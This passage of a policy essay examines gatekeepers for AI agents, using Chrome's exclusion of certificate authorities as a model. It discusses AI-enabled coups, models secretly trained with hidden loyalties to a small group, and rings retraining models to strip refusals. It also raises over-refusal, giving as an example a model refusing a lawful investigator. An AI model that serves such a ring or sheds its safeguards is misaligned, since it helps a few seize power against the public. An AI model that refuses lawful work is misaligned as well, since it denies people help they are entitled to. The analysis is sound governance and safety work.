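The logs' timestamps make exclusion less disruptive. Chrome can reject just the certificates logged after a certain date and let older ones keep working until they expire. An authority can't easily backdate a certificate, because the log signs the timestamp. A market for agents could copy this by refusing new bids from an excluded supplier while letting that supplier's agents complete existing deliveries.

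None of these exclusions required proof of anyone's intentions. Chrome's developers only had to decide whether they could still rely on an authority, which is much easier than proving a crime. The hospital could also reject any bid that lacks a receipt from D's log, and stop accepting certificates from any organisation that vouches for false owners. These rules would catch hidden bids and false identities, but not the rigged tender.

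### When officials belong to the ring

A ring that includes the government may control the gatekeepers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for many people to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems would face less risk of such refusals.

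Davidson and colleagues worry about three developments. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve a small group while it appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. They recommend that developers train models not to assist coups and let several outside parties test them for hidden loyalties. They also say that governments should buy military AI from more than one provider, and that no single person should direct enough of it to seize power.

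O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following agents especially important in government because punishment is unreliable there. Legal immunity often protects the state and its officials from lawsuits over unlawful acts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof, before agents receive any government power, that they will obey the law even when someone tells them not to.

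A government ring could try to remove such safeguards by ordering the provider to supply a version that doesn't refuse. If the ring has its own copy of the model, a few specialists may be able to retrain it. The ring could also replace uncooperative approvers. Three ministries are not independent approvers if one president can dismiss all three ministers, so at least one required approver should be a court, the legislature or another body that the president can't dismiss.

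Having agents follow the law also protects only partly, because a ring that controls the legislature can change the law. In a constitutional crisis, both sides may claim to be the legal government, and an agent would have to choose between them. If it chose wrongly, it could help a coup or stop a legitimate government from responding to one. The developer's training choices could then affect who governs, which is another reason to use several providers.

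### Objections to gatekeepers

Gatekeepers can abuse the power to exclude, and even a well-meant decision can affect many people. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced on 3 December that it intends Chrome to stop trusting authorities' keys of one type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. Website owners who depend on such a key have about 15 weeks to get a new certificate before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning. Google's stated reason is that preparing for quantum computers is becoming more urgent. The decision may be right, but one company made it for every website that wants to reach Chrome's users.

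Exclusion can also strengthen large competitors. Firmaprofesional was excluded even though none of the seven certificates that broke the rule had been used to issue a website certificate. It moved its website certificate business to DigiCert, which had also taken over Symantec's. Exclusion also burdens customers. eMudhra first estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

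Chrome limits its own power somewhat by publishing its rules in advance and giving reasons when it excludes a certificate authority. Users and companies can also still choose to trust an excluded authority on their own computers, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. A gatekeeper for agents should also have to offer an appeal to someone it doesn't control.

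Having several gatekeepers reduces the power of each, but the effect depends on how their decisions are combined. If any one of three marketplaces can admit A's agent to the hospital's tenders, the ring will look for the most lenient one. If all three have to admit it, any of them can shut out an honest supplier. Requiring approval from two of the three is a reasonable compromise, as long as the marketplaces have different owners.

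Gatekeepers will block some lawful activity because they have to decide before all the facts are known. For example, a model might refuse to help an investigator studying forged test reports because the questions resemble a forger's. A gatekeeper will refuse too often if people blame it for every harm it lets through but not for the lawful activity it blocks. The scheme should therefore publish how many refusals it later reverses and how long the reviews take.

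These checks also reduce privacy, because a gatekeeper needs information to decide. DigiCert notes that some customers used to keep certificates out of the logs because the web addresses revealed private plans or details of their networks. Since June 2026 it has logged all its new public certificates, and customers who want secrecy have to use private ones.

To limit what agents reveal, Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry that would give each agent a pseudonym, like a licence plate. A trading partner could check that an agent has a registered owner without learning who it is, and could ask for more information before a riskier transaction. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it through a legal process if the agent caused harm. This would protect honest companies from curious competitors. But the registry would have to be independent of the ring, and the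 competition authority would need a way to tell when two pseudonyms belong to the same owner.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. No model provider can refuse service to a ring that runs one on its own computers, and the ring can retrain the model to remove refusals. Other checks still work if the scheme needs someone else's cooperation. The pump suppliers, for example, need the hospital to accept and pay for their pumps, whatever model they use. A ring that launches a cyberattack from its own computers needs nobody's consent, so the victims have to rely on their own defences.
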